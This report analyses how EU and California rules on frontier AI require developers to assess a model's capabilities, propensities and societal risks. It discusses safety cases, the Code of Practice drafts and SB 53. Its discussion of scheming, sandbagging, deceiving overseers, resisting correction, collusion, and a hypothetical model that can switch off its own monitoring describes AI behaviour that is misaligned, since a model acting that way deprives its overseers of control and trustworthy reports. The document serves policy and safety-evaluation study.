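# Legal requirements to assess AI models' propensities and societal risks

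## Capability, propensity and societal risk, and the laws that name them

Laws in the European Union and some US states require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the risks those models pose and to report on them to a regulator or the public. The laws apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program, answer questions and act through other software. The EU's rules began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and other US states have followed. Before that, developers tested their models largely as they saw fit, mostly to learn whether a model could help with something catastrophic, such as building a biological weapon. Parts of the new rules also cover how a model tends to behave and how it affects people and institutions.

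### Four terms

Take a lie about an election: a false report, two days before the vote, that one candidate has withdrawn.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. To test whether a model can write a convincing false report, a researcher asks for one outright, rewords the request if the first drafts are poor, removes the model's trained refusals if necessary, and checks how many readers believe the result. A model that produces a convincing report in this test has the capability, even if ordinary users would never see such a report from it.

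*Propensity* is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, whatever else it could do. For example, when a campaign volunteer asks for a message that will bring supporters to the polls, without asking for a lie, the model's propensity is how often it makes up a candidate's withdrawal. Two models of equal capability can differ completely in propensity. A propensity does not imply any intention. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or present invented things as fact.

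An *affordance* is something that a model's setting makes possible, through its tools, users and oversight. In a chat window, the false report reaches one volunteer, who may delete it. If the same model has the passwords to the campaign's social media accounts and nobody reads the posts before they go out, it can publish the report immediately.

The *societal effect* is what happens once voters read the report. Some believe it and stay at home, some look it up and disregard it, and some decide that nothing they read that week deserves trust. The number in each group depends on the post's reach, newspaper coverage and how close the race is, so testing the model alone cannot reveal the effect. A *societal risk* is a risk of harm to many people or to institutions, such as public health, rights or elections. It might come from many small falsehoods rather than one catastrophic event.

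Capability and propensity also need different mathematical models. The standard model in psychological testing gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the probability of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this cannot be right for propensities, because too much and too little can both do damage. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Without the upper limit,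 the formula reduces to the ordinary capability curve.

Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model that is too reckless or too timid chooses badly. Similarly, an election assistant that is too ready to assert things invents news, while one that is too reluctant won't tell a voter when the polls close.

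Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to steer six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of a trait. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. This is decent evidence that propensities can be measured, but weak evidence about dangerous ones, since the experiments covered four traits, one of them a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the materials to 28 traits, and cites the EU's code of practice as one reason to measure propensities.

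### Why developers began with capability

Several leading developers had written safety frameworks, documents saying how they assess and limit severe risks, before any law required one. These frameworks relied mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer would add safeguards or hold the model back. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they were free to define by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting of use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in such frameworks.

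There was a reasonable case for relying mainly on capability. Other industries set limits on risk itself. US aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that such limits were better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk were far too unreliable to support them. It advised companies to define acceptable risk, use that definition to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on capability.

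Behind the thresholds lies what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument. If a model cannot do the harm, nobody need ask whether it would. The argument runs in steps:

1. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the model itself could bring about a catastrophe.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans either.
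3. The developer trains the model further on the proxy tasks, to draw out whatever ability is there.
4. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, for as long as its abilities stay where they are.

If the testers push the model hard enough, its score on a test like this works as an upper bound on what ordinary users will get out of it.

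Propensity tests give no such bound. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles to treating good behaviour in tests as evidence of safety: conditions in use differ from those in testing, and rare inputs may trigger terrible behaviour that the tests missed. To illustrate the second, suppose a model makes up election news in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. Pushing the model harder in tests doesn't straightforwardly solve this, because a propensity is a tendency in particular circumstances, and pressure changes those circumstances.

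### When the model is able

The inability argument was never conclusive, because it holds only if the red team is about as inventive as the attackers, who may later connect the model to software the team did not think of. Its larger weakness is that it no longer applies once models pass dangerous-capability tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The test is therefore most informative while models fail it. Once they pass, someone has to decide who carries the burden of proof. The same paper cites Miotti and Wasil, who argue that developers should carry it by producing positive evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk sectors do.

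If a model is capable of serious harm, the evidence that it is safe must concern either its safeguards or its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts this for deliberate misuse. It treats lack of capability as a core argument that a model is safe, and calls for explicit safeguards when a model has the capability. Companies had already begun to emphasise different kinds of evidence. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic mainly argued that, before it added safeguards, its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities, while Google stressed how often its safeguarded models refused harmful requests. A refusal rate is a narrow measure of propensity, because it doesn't show whether a model will lie when nobody has asked it to.

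DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, relied on an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one addressed "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human operator and enough awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini's results on proxy tasks ruled out this combination. The argument therefore did not need to establish whether Gemini was inclined to scheme, but it would no longer hold for a more capable model that had both abilities.

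In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six outside reviewers (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) praised the case's clarity but raised what they called a fundamental concern. The safety case depends on the model lacking situational awareness and some of the skills that make up stealth, but the developer is building these abilities because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would invalidate it.

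They also doubted that causing severe harm requires much stealth. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The damage from the CrowdStrike update was above it, and resulted from an ordinary mistake by people with privileged access.

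### The AI Act, the Code and SB 53

The EU's AI Act is a binding regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The most relevant provision here, *Article 55*, binds providers of models with "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*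 (2025). The delay that EU governments approved in June 2026 applies to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, not to these duties. Article 55 does not mention propensities. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities" and negative effects on public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet those duties, and its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") covers Article 55. Thirteen independent experts drafted the full document, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta declined to sign. The Code does name propensities, since signatories commit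 to evaluating a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million. The act requires these larger developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds based on models' capabilities, and to release summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

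These instruments also differ in legal force. Article 55 imposes a duty. The Code is one way for providers to show that they have met it, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET overstates the Code's legal effect when it writes that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which the Act attaches to formal European standards. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

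Suppose a developer never checks whether its model makes up election news without being asked. Under Article 55, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, could ask whether the evaluations were state of the art and whether the developer had assessed the risk to elections. If the developer has signed the Code, skipping the check arguably weakens its proof of compliance but is not an offence in itself. Skipping it would breach SB 53 only if the developer's own framework promised the check or the developer misled the public about it.

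### Two questions, and what could answer them

Do the rules compel developers to measure anything beyond capability? And does compliance yield information that could change a decision about a model, such as whether to release it, restrict it or add safeguards? The answers can differ, because a developer might run a required propensity test whose result nobody would ever act on. Outsiders have trouble telling this kind of box-ticking from testing that informs decisions. Barrett and colleagues could not establish from public documents whether DeepMind's safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

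The legal texts show what a regulator could demand, but not what it will insist on. The Code uses words like "appropriate" throughout, which leaves much open to dispute. Theory and the history of compulsory assessment in older fields can explain why such duties do or don't become mere paperwork, but only by analogy.

Developers' published documents are better evidence of what companies test. A test's absence from them doesn't prove that the company skipped it, because signatories of the Code also send the AI Office confidential Model Reports that may contain more. Research on the tests themselves helps show whether a propensity measured in the laboratory would also appear in use, but even a sound test may go unused. Measuring effects on voters, patients or children requires studying people, though such studies tend to arrive late, and it is hard to attribute an effect to one model. Incidents,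 complaints and enforcement come closest to showing whether an assessment changed anything. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties only since August 2026, so a lack of cases so far could mean either good compliance or that nobody has looked yet.

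## What the EU Code of Practice requires developers to assess

The Code is the most detailed of the new rules. CSET describes it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. Its 40 pages contain ten commitments, each divided into numbered Measures, and four appendices. The Code requires a lot of testing, but a few phrases, such as "and/or" and "may additionally", determine whether any of it must concern propensities or effects on society.

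A signatory must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. These don't have to meet the quality standards for the full assessment.

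### Which risks go on the list

Measure 2.1 puts four specified risks on every signatory's list. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, define them roughly as follows:

- *CBRN*: risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- *Cyber offence*: risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
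- *Harmful manipulation*: risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.
- *Loss of control*: risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The Code defines CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation risks by what a model enables, which is mostly a matter of capability. The manipulation definition mentions enhanced capabilities for persuasion and deception, but not how often a model manipulates people unasked. By contrast, the definition of loss of control lists misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals and power-seeking as possible causes, alongside abilities such as self-replication.

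The specified risk of harmful manipulation arguably doesn't cover the invented election news from the previous section, because nobody is strategically distorting anything when a model makes up a candidate's withdrawal while helping a volunteer with a routine message. The risk does cover a campaign that uses a model to write thousands of targeted lies.

A developer that has signed the Code must analyse any other risk only if it decides that the risk is systemic. It starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these it lists risks that could be systemic, using the Code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes, the environment, concentration of power and false or hateful content. It then examines the nature and sources of each listed risk to decide whether it is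 systemic.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The condition about capabilities could remove most societal risks from the list. Much weaker models also invent news, probably more often, so a developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The AI Office could reply that a capable model writes a more believable report, that people check its work less, and that campaigns will hand their social media accounts only to a model good enough to run them. The wording allows both readings, but under the Code, signatories must resolve doubts about this appendix by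 interpreting it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. This favours the broader reading but doesn't rule out the narrower one.

Propensities enter here too, among the possible sources of risk. Samwald and colleagues list ten:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
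4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure where information came from
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests
8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking"
9. "colluding" with other AI models or systems
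10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

The Code's list is broad and includes bias and unreliability, which cause most of their harm in everyday use. Signatories use the list to identify risks, but no Measure requires them to test for each item. A developer could discuss discriminatory bias in a paragraph, conclude that it creates no systemic risk, and never measure it.

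### What the evaluations must measure

For each risk on the list, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). These need only be "appropriate" in number and detail. The signatory also gathers information that isn't specific to one model (Measure 3.1), from sources such as research literature and incident databases. The Code suggests methods including surveys and interviews about effects on vulnerable groups, but the signatory chooses which to use.

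Measure 3.2 commits signatories to running model evaluations that assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". In ordinary usage, "and/or" means that any one of the four is enough, so testing only capabilities is consistent with the wording.

A developer can't rely on that wording alone, though. The evaluations must suit the model and the risk, and the recitals say that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. For loss of control, this comes close to the inability argument. A capability test may be enough for a model that clearly cannot evade oversight or copy itself. If a model can do these things, an evaluation that ignores whether it would do them is hard to call appropriate. This is the best legal argument that the Code compels developers to measure propensities. It is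 weaker for deliberate misuse, where a developer can instead point to evidence that its safeguards work.

The evaluations must also include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour as well as scoring the model on known tasks. Of the compulsory activities, this is the most likely to reveal a propensity that nobody had thought to measure. However, the Code sets no minimum amount, and the stated purpose of the testing is to understand a particular systemic risk, so developers need not do it for risks they have not identified.

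Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate, reproducible and usable as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Developers must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model detects a test and deliberately does badly. Even a developer that cares only about capability therefore has to pay some attention to how the model behaves during testing.

The appendix is less clear about how to measure a propensity once a developer decides to. It requires "elicitation", technical work that draws out the full range of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. Elicitation gives the upper bound on a capability described in the previous section, but for a propensity it gives the worst behaviour that pressure can produce, which may be far from the ordinary rate. The requirement that tests match the expected context of use, including the tools the model will have,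 is more useful here. A developer that wants to know how often its election assistant invents news should test it under those expected conditions and treat the heavily elicited result as a worst case.

The Code of Practice requires developers to give evaluators enough computing power and time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, unless the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

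### From test results to a decision

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to map the pathways by which each harm could occur, and Measure 3.4 to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. For harm that the model itself might initiate, any estimate of probability requires an assumption about the model's propensity. The chance that a capable model disables its monitoring, for example, depends on how often it would do so given the opportunity. But the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", which a developer can arrive at without measuring how the model behaves.

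Measure 4.1 requires developers to set risk tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Developers must define them in terms of capabilities and "may additionally" include propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but developers may use different criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers don't suit.

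A developer that treats discrimination as a systemic risk could set a limit based only on how much worse its model treats one group than another. Oddly, for loss of control, where propensities matter most, the developer has to base its tiers on capability. If the tiers don't also include propensities, a model could become much more deceptive without moving up a tier.

The decision must take into account everything the developer learned in its analysis, which partly solves this problem. If a test shows that a model often deceives people, the developer can't disregard the result just because its tiers don't mention deception. But this requirement also gives developers a reason not to run optional tests.

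Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and later changes. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. On paper, this is strong protection against assessments becoming a box-ticking exercise.

Under the Code, developers write their own criteria for accepting systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, a commentary by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting consultations, objects that commercial actors should not decide which risks to society are acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues warn more generally that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. ALLAI also rejects the idea that any systemic risk can be acceptable. This is less convincing, because any release of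 a powerful model carries some risk, which the company accepts whether or not it says how much. The objection to developers making the decision is better founded, though the Code requires them to justify their criteria to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office receives

The wording on the Model Report is firmer. Measure 7.1 requires a high-level description of the model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", and of how these differ from those of the developer's other models on the market. Because the list uses "and" rather than "or", a developer that tested only capabilities must still describe propensities, although it could base a high-level description on casual observation.

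The report must also set out how the developer intends the model to operate: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). The AI Office can then compare the model's behaviour with this specification. If the specification tells the model not to present unverified news as fact, every invented withdrawal violates it and can be counted, though no Measure requires the developer to count them.

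Measure 7.3 requires developers to report the results, method, scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The samples show officials what a test looked like, which can expose a badly designed task that the score alone would not reveal, but five are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its outputs, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including an example (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05), and a 95% chance takes about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and even if it doesn't, the developer must include particular outputs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

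Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation, how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case had wanted a similar statement of what would invalidate the case. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any reports from external evaluators or justify having none.

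Developers share most of this only with the AI Office. The Code requires them to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects after its release. They must consider methods such as collecting user feedback, talking to affected groups and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

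The rules on reporting incidents cover more kinds of harm than the rules on testing. Under Commitment 9, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within fifteen. The fifteen-day limit also applies to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that didn't list discrimination as a systemic risk would still have to report such a breach if it learned that its model had led to one.

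### The exemption for similar models

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For the risk in question, the developer can skip external evaluations before release and need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also need not publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to carry out its own evaluations.

The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. A model that was already on the market can therefore serve as the standard of safety even if nobody tested its propensities, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

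The new model must then meet further conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the old one on "light-weight benchmarks", apart from small differences. It must also have no "known differences" in its characteristics, including propensities, that would foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

A lack of testing can help a developer qualify for the exemption for similar models, because a developer that hasn't measured either model's propensities doesn't know of any difference between them. Samwald and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and require a wide safety margin where information is missing, but it is hard to see how anyone would add a margin to a quantity that nobody has measured. ALLAI objects to the exemption because similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses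 them, where and how.

A new flagship model usually won't qualify for the exemption because it will outscore its predecessors. The exemption probably matters more for smaller, cheaper versions, which may have more users.

### How societal risks moved between drafts

The emphasis on capability grew during the drafting. The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a summary by the think tank CSIS. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required signatories to treat six risks as systemic. Four were CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The other two were large-scale discrimination and a broad category of persuasion and manipulation, which included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Signatories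 also had to sort both dangerous capabilities and dangerous propensities into tiers of severity.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, cut the required list to five risks by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list, and the drafters now described it as a risk "from model propensities". This linked a propensity to a required risk more directly than anything in the final text. The drafters removed the references to media trust and homogenised knowledge, and put privacy and intimate images made without consent on a secondary list of risks to consider. Developers could now define their tiers by capability, harmful scenarios, expected harm or some combination of these, but the final version made capability compulsory.

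In March 2025, the third draft moved discrimination from the required risks to the optional ones, which also included privacy. A developer had to assess optional risks further only if it judged them specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters said these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including EU rules on data protection and online platforms.

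CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by a digital-rights group, went through those laws one by one and found gaps in each:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems in high-risk uses, and many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk.
- Even for a high-risk product, its maker need only deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design. It usually can't remove a bias in someone else's model.
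- Data protection law does apply to some models, but regulators decide case by case which ones, and leave much of the choice of safeguards to the provider.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act has no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights at all.

The drafters had a point, because whether a biased tendency becomes illegal discrimination depends heavily on what an employer or a bank does with the model. They had already asked in the second draft whether model providers could meaningfully assess a risk at their level. But a provider can measure the tendency itself and is the company best placed to reduce it. The argument based on other laws has also weakened since then, because the EU has delayed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest,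 as Gardhouse and colleagues report.

CDT also disputed the claim that such risks have nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. It also pointed out that making these risks optional meant developers had to set risk tiers only for the required risks, and external assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had chosen. The final text keeps the limit on what external assessors must examine.

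Industry was also unhappy, for other reasons. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, to the list of required risks in both the first and third drafts. It welcomed plans to update the Code regularly, because companies could then focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead. The trade outlet ActuIA reported that large technology companies still found the third draft too restrictive, while several NGOs accused the Commission of giving in to them.

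The final text replaced the division between required and optional risks with the five broad types. Developers must treat the four specified risks as systemic whatever their analysis concludes, but they must treat discrimination as systemic only if they decide that it is. They now have to consider it, which is an improvement on the third draft, but the first two drafts had required them to treat it as systemic. ALLAI welcomed the final text's change and concluded that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary, which is too generous. It also complains that closed-door workshops with model providers followed the last open rounds of feedback, and that the result relies heavily on companies' existing practices.

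The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made two less noticed changes that affect how substantive the assessments are: it removed the second draft's numerical indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead. One indicator was the percentage of identified risks with a defined "unacceptable" tier, with a target of 100%. Removing the indicators probably did little harm, because a developer could meet such a target by filling in a template.

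In the more troubling change, the drafters removed the first draft's requirement that a developer's report match what it had used internally to make its decision. Some respondents had called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start to demand approval before staff could do any research on systemic risks. Under the final text, a developer must describe how it made its decision, but it can send the AI Office a different document from the one its executives read.

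### One model, two readings

Suppose a signatory is about to release Lantern, an invented model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Lantern will power a chat assistant and an agent that can manage a customer's email and social media accounts. It offers little help with weapons, but it is good at hacking, and in tests it can sometimes switch off the software that monitors it. It outscores the company's earlier models, so the exemption for similar models does not apply.

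On the least demanding reading of the Code, the company lists election falsehoods, discrimination and harm to mental health as possible risks, notes that weaker models cause them too, and concludes that none is systemic. It then assesses only the four specified risks, with one short scenario for each. Its evaluations measure capability, with a modest session of open-ended testing and some checks for sandbagging. It also defines its risk tiers by capability alone. For loss of control, the next tier requires that a model can switch off monitoring reliably and copy itself to outside computers, and Lantern has not reached that tier. A public call for external evaluators brings in qualified teams for three of the risks but none for manipulation. The Model Report contains a paragraph on propensities, based on what staff noticed during training.

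On the fullest reading, the company decides that the three societal risks are systemic, because Lantern's skill is what leads people to trust it with public accounts, job applications and long personal conversations. It writes several scenarios for each risk, including ones in which nobody intends any harm. It then tests what Lantern does in those situations, as well as what it can do. The two readings would produce roughly these tests:

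| Risk | Least demanding reading | Added on the fullest reading |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Question sets and planning tasks on weapons | A study of whether novices get further with Lantern than without it |
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises | Whether the agent attacks systems outside its permission during ordinary security work |
| Loss of control | Whether Lantern can evade monitoring, copy itself or automate AI research | Whether it deceives its overseers or resists correction when its instructions conflict, alone and alongside other agents |
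| Harmful manipulation | How persuasive Lantern is when told to persuade | Whether it manipulates people unasked in long conversations, and whether their beliefs change |
| False election news | None | How often it invents news during routine campaign work, with and without access to the accounts |
| Discrimination | None | Pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name or dialect |
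| Mental health | None | Long conversations with simulated users in distress |

Both versions would also test Lantern's safeguards, to the extent that the company relies on them when it calls a risk acceptable.

The fullest reading can require a lot of testing. Suppose the company decides that Lantern may invent election news in no more than one routine conversation in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that Lantern meets this limit, the company would need about 300,000 test conversations with no invented election news. Those conversations would also have to resemble real campaign work closely enough for the result to apply to it.

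If the company chose the least demanding reading, the AI Office would have its strongest case on loss of control. Lantern can sometimes switch off its monitoring, so the capability tests have not ruled out the risk, and the next thing to assess is whether it would do so in use. The company could answer that it has met its own capability tier and that "and/or" let it choose what to measure. The AI Office ought to win that argument, because the Code's stated purpose supports its position.

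The AI Office would have weaker grounds for intervening on election news. The Model Report must describe how the company identified its risks, so officials could see that it had considered election falsehoods and challenge its reasons for dropping them. They might persuade the company to put the risk back on the list. But the Code would give them little basis for insisting on 300,000 conversations, because the company could still choose its own acceptance criteria and estimate the probability as "unlikely".

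## What California, New York and Illinois require

California's law, SB 53, would not cover Lantern. Its developer trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU's rules but only half of SB 53's threshold. Suppose the company later trains a larger successor, Lantern 2, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 covers this model, and because the company's revenues exceed $500 million, the company has the heavier set of duties.

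### What a developer must publish and report

The act, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the threshold, counting the computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer, none of which requires testing the model.

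Companies above the revenue line must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice
2. thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. safeguards that follow from those assessments
4. review of the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
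5. the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updates to the framework
7. the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
8. critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The transparency report for each new model must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. A system card can serve as this report.

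The company sends a summary of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

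The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. Their reports may be the Attorney General's best chance of learning that a company skipped a promised test.

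### The definition of catastrophic risk

The framework, the assessments and most of the incident rules depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion worth of property damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

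- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

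Because of the requirement about supervision, the definition appears to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs Lantern 2 and checks each step, however much damage the attack causes. The EU Code's cyber offence risk would cover that attack.

### Where the text reaches propensity

Two of the three kinds of conduct are things a model does without supervision or against someone's wishes, so the risk depends partly on how often the model would do them. SB 53 does not use the word "propensity" for this.

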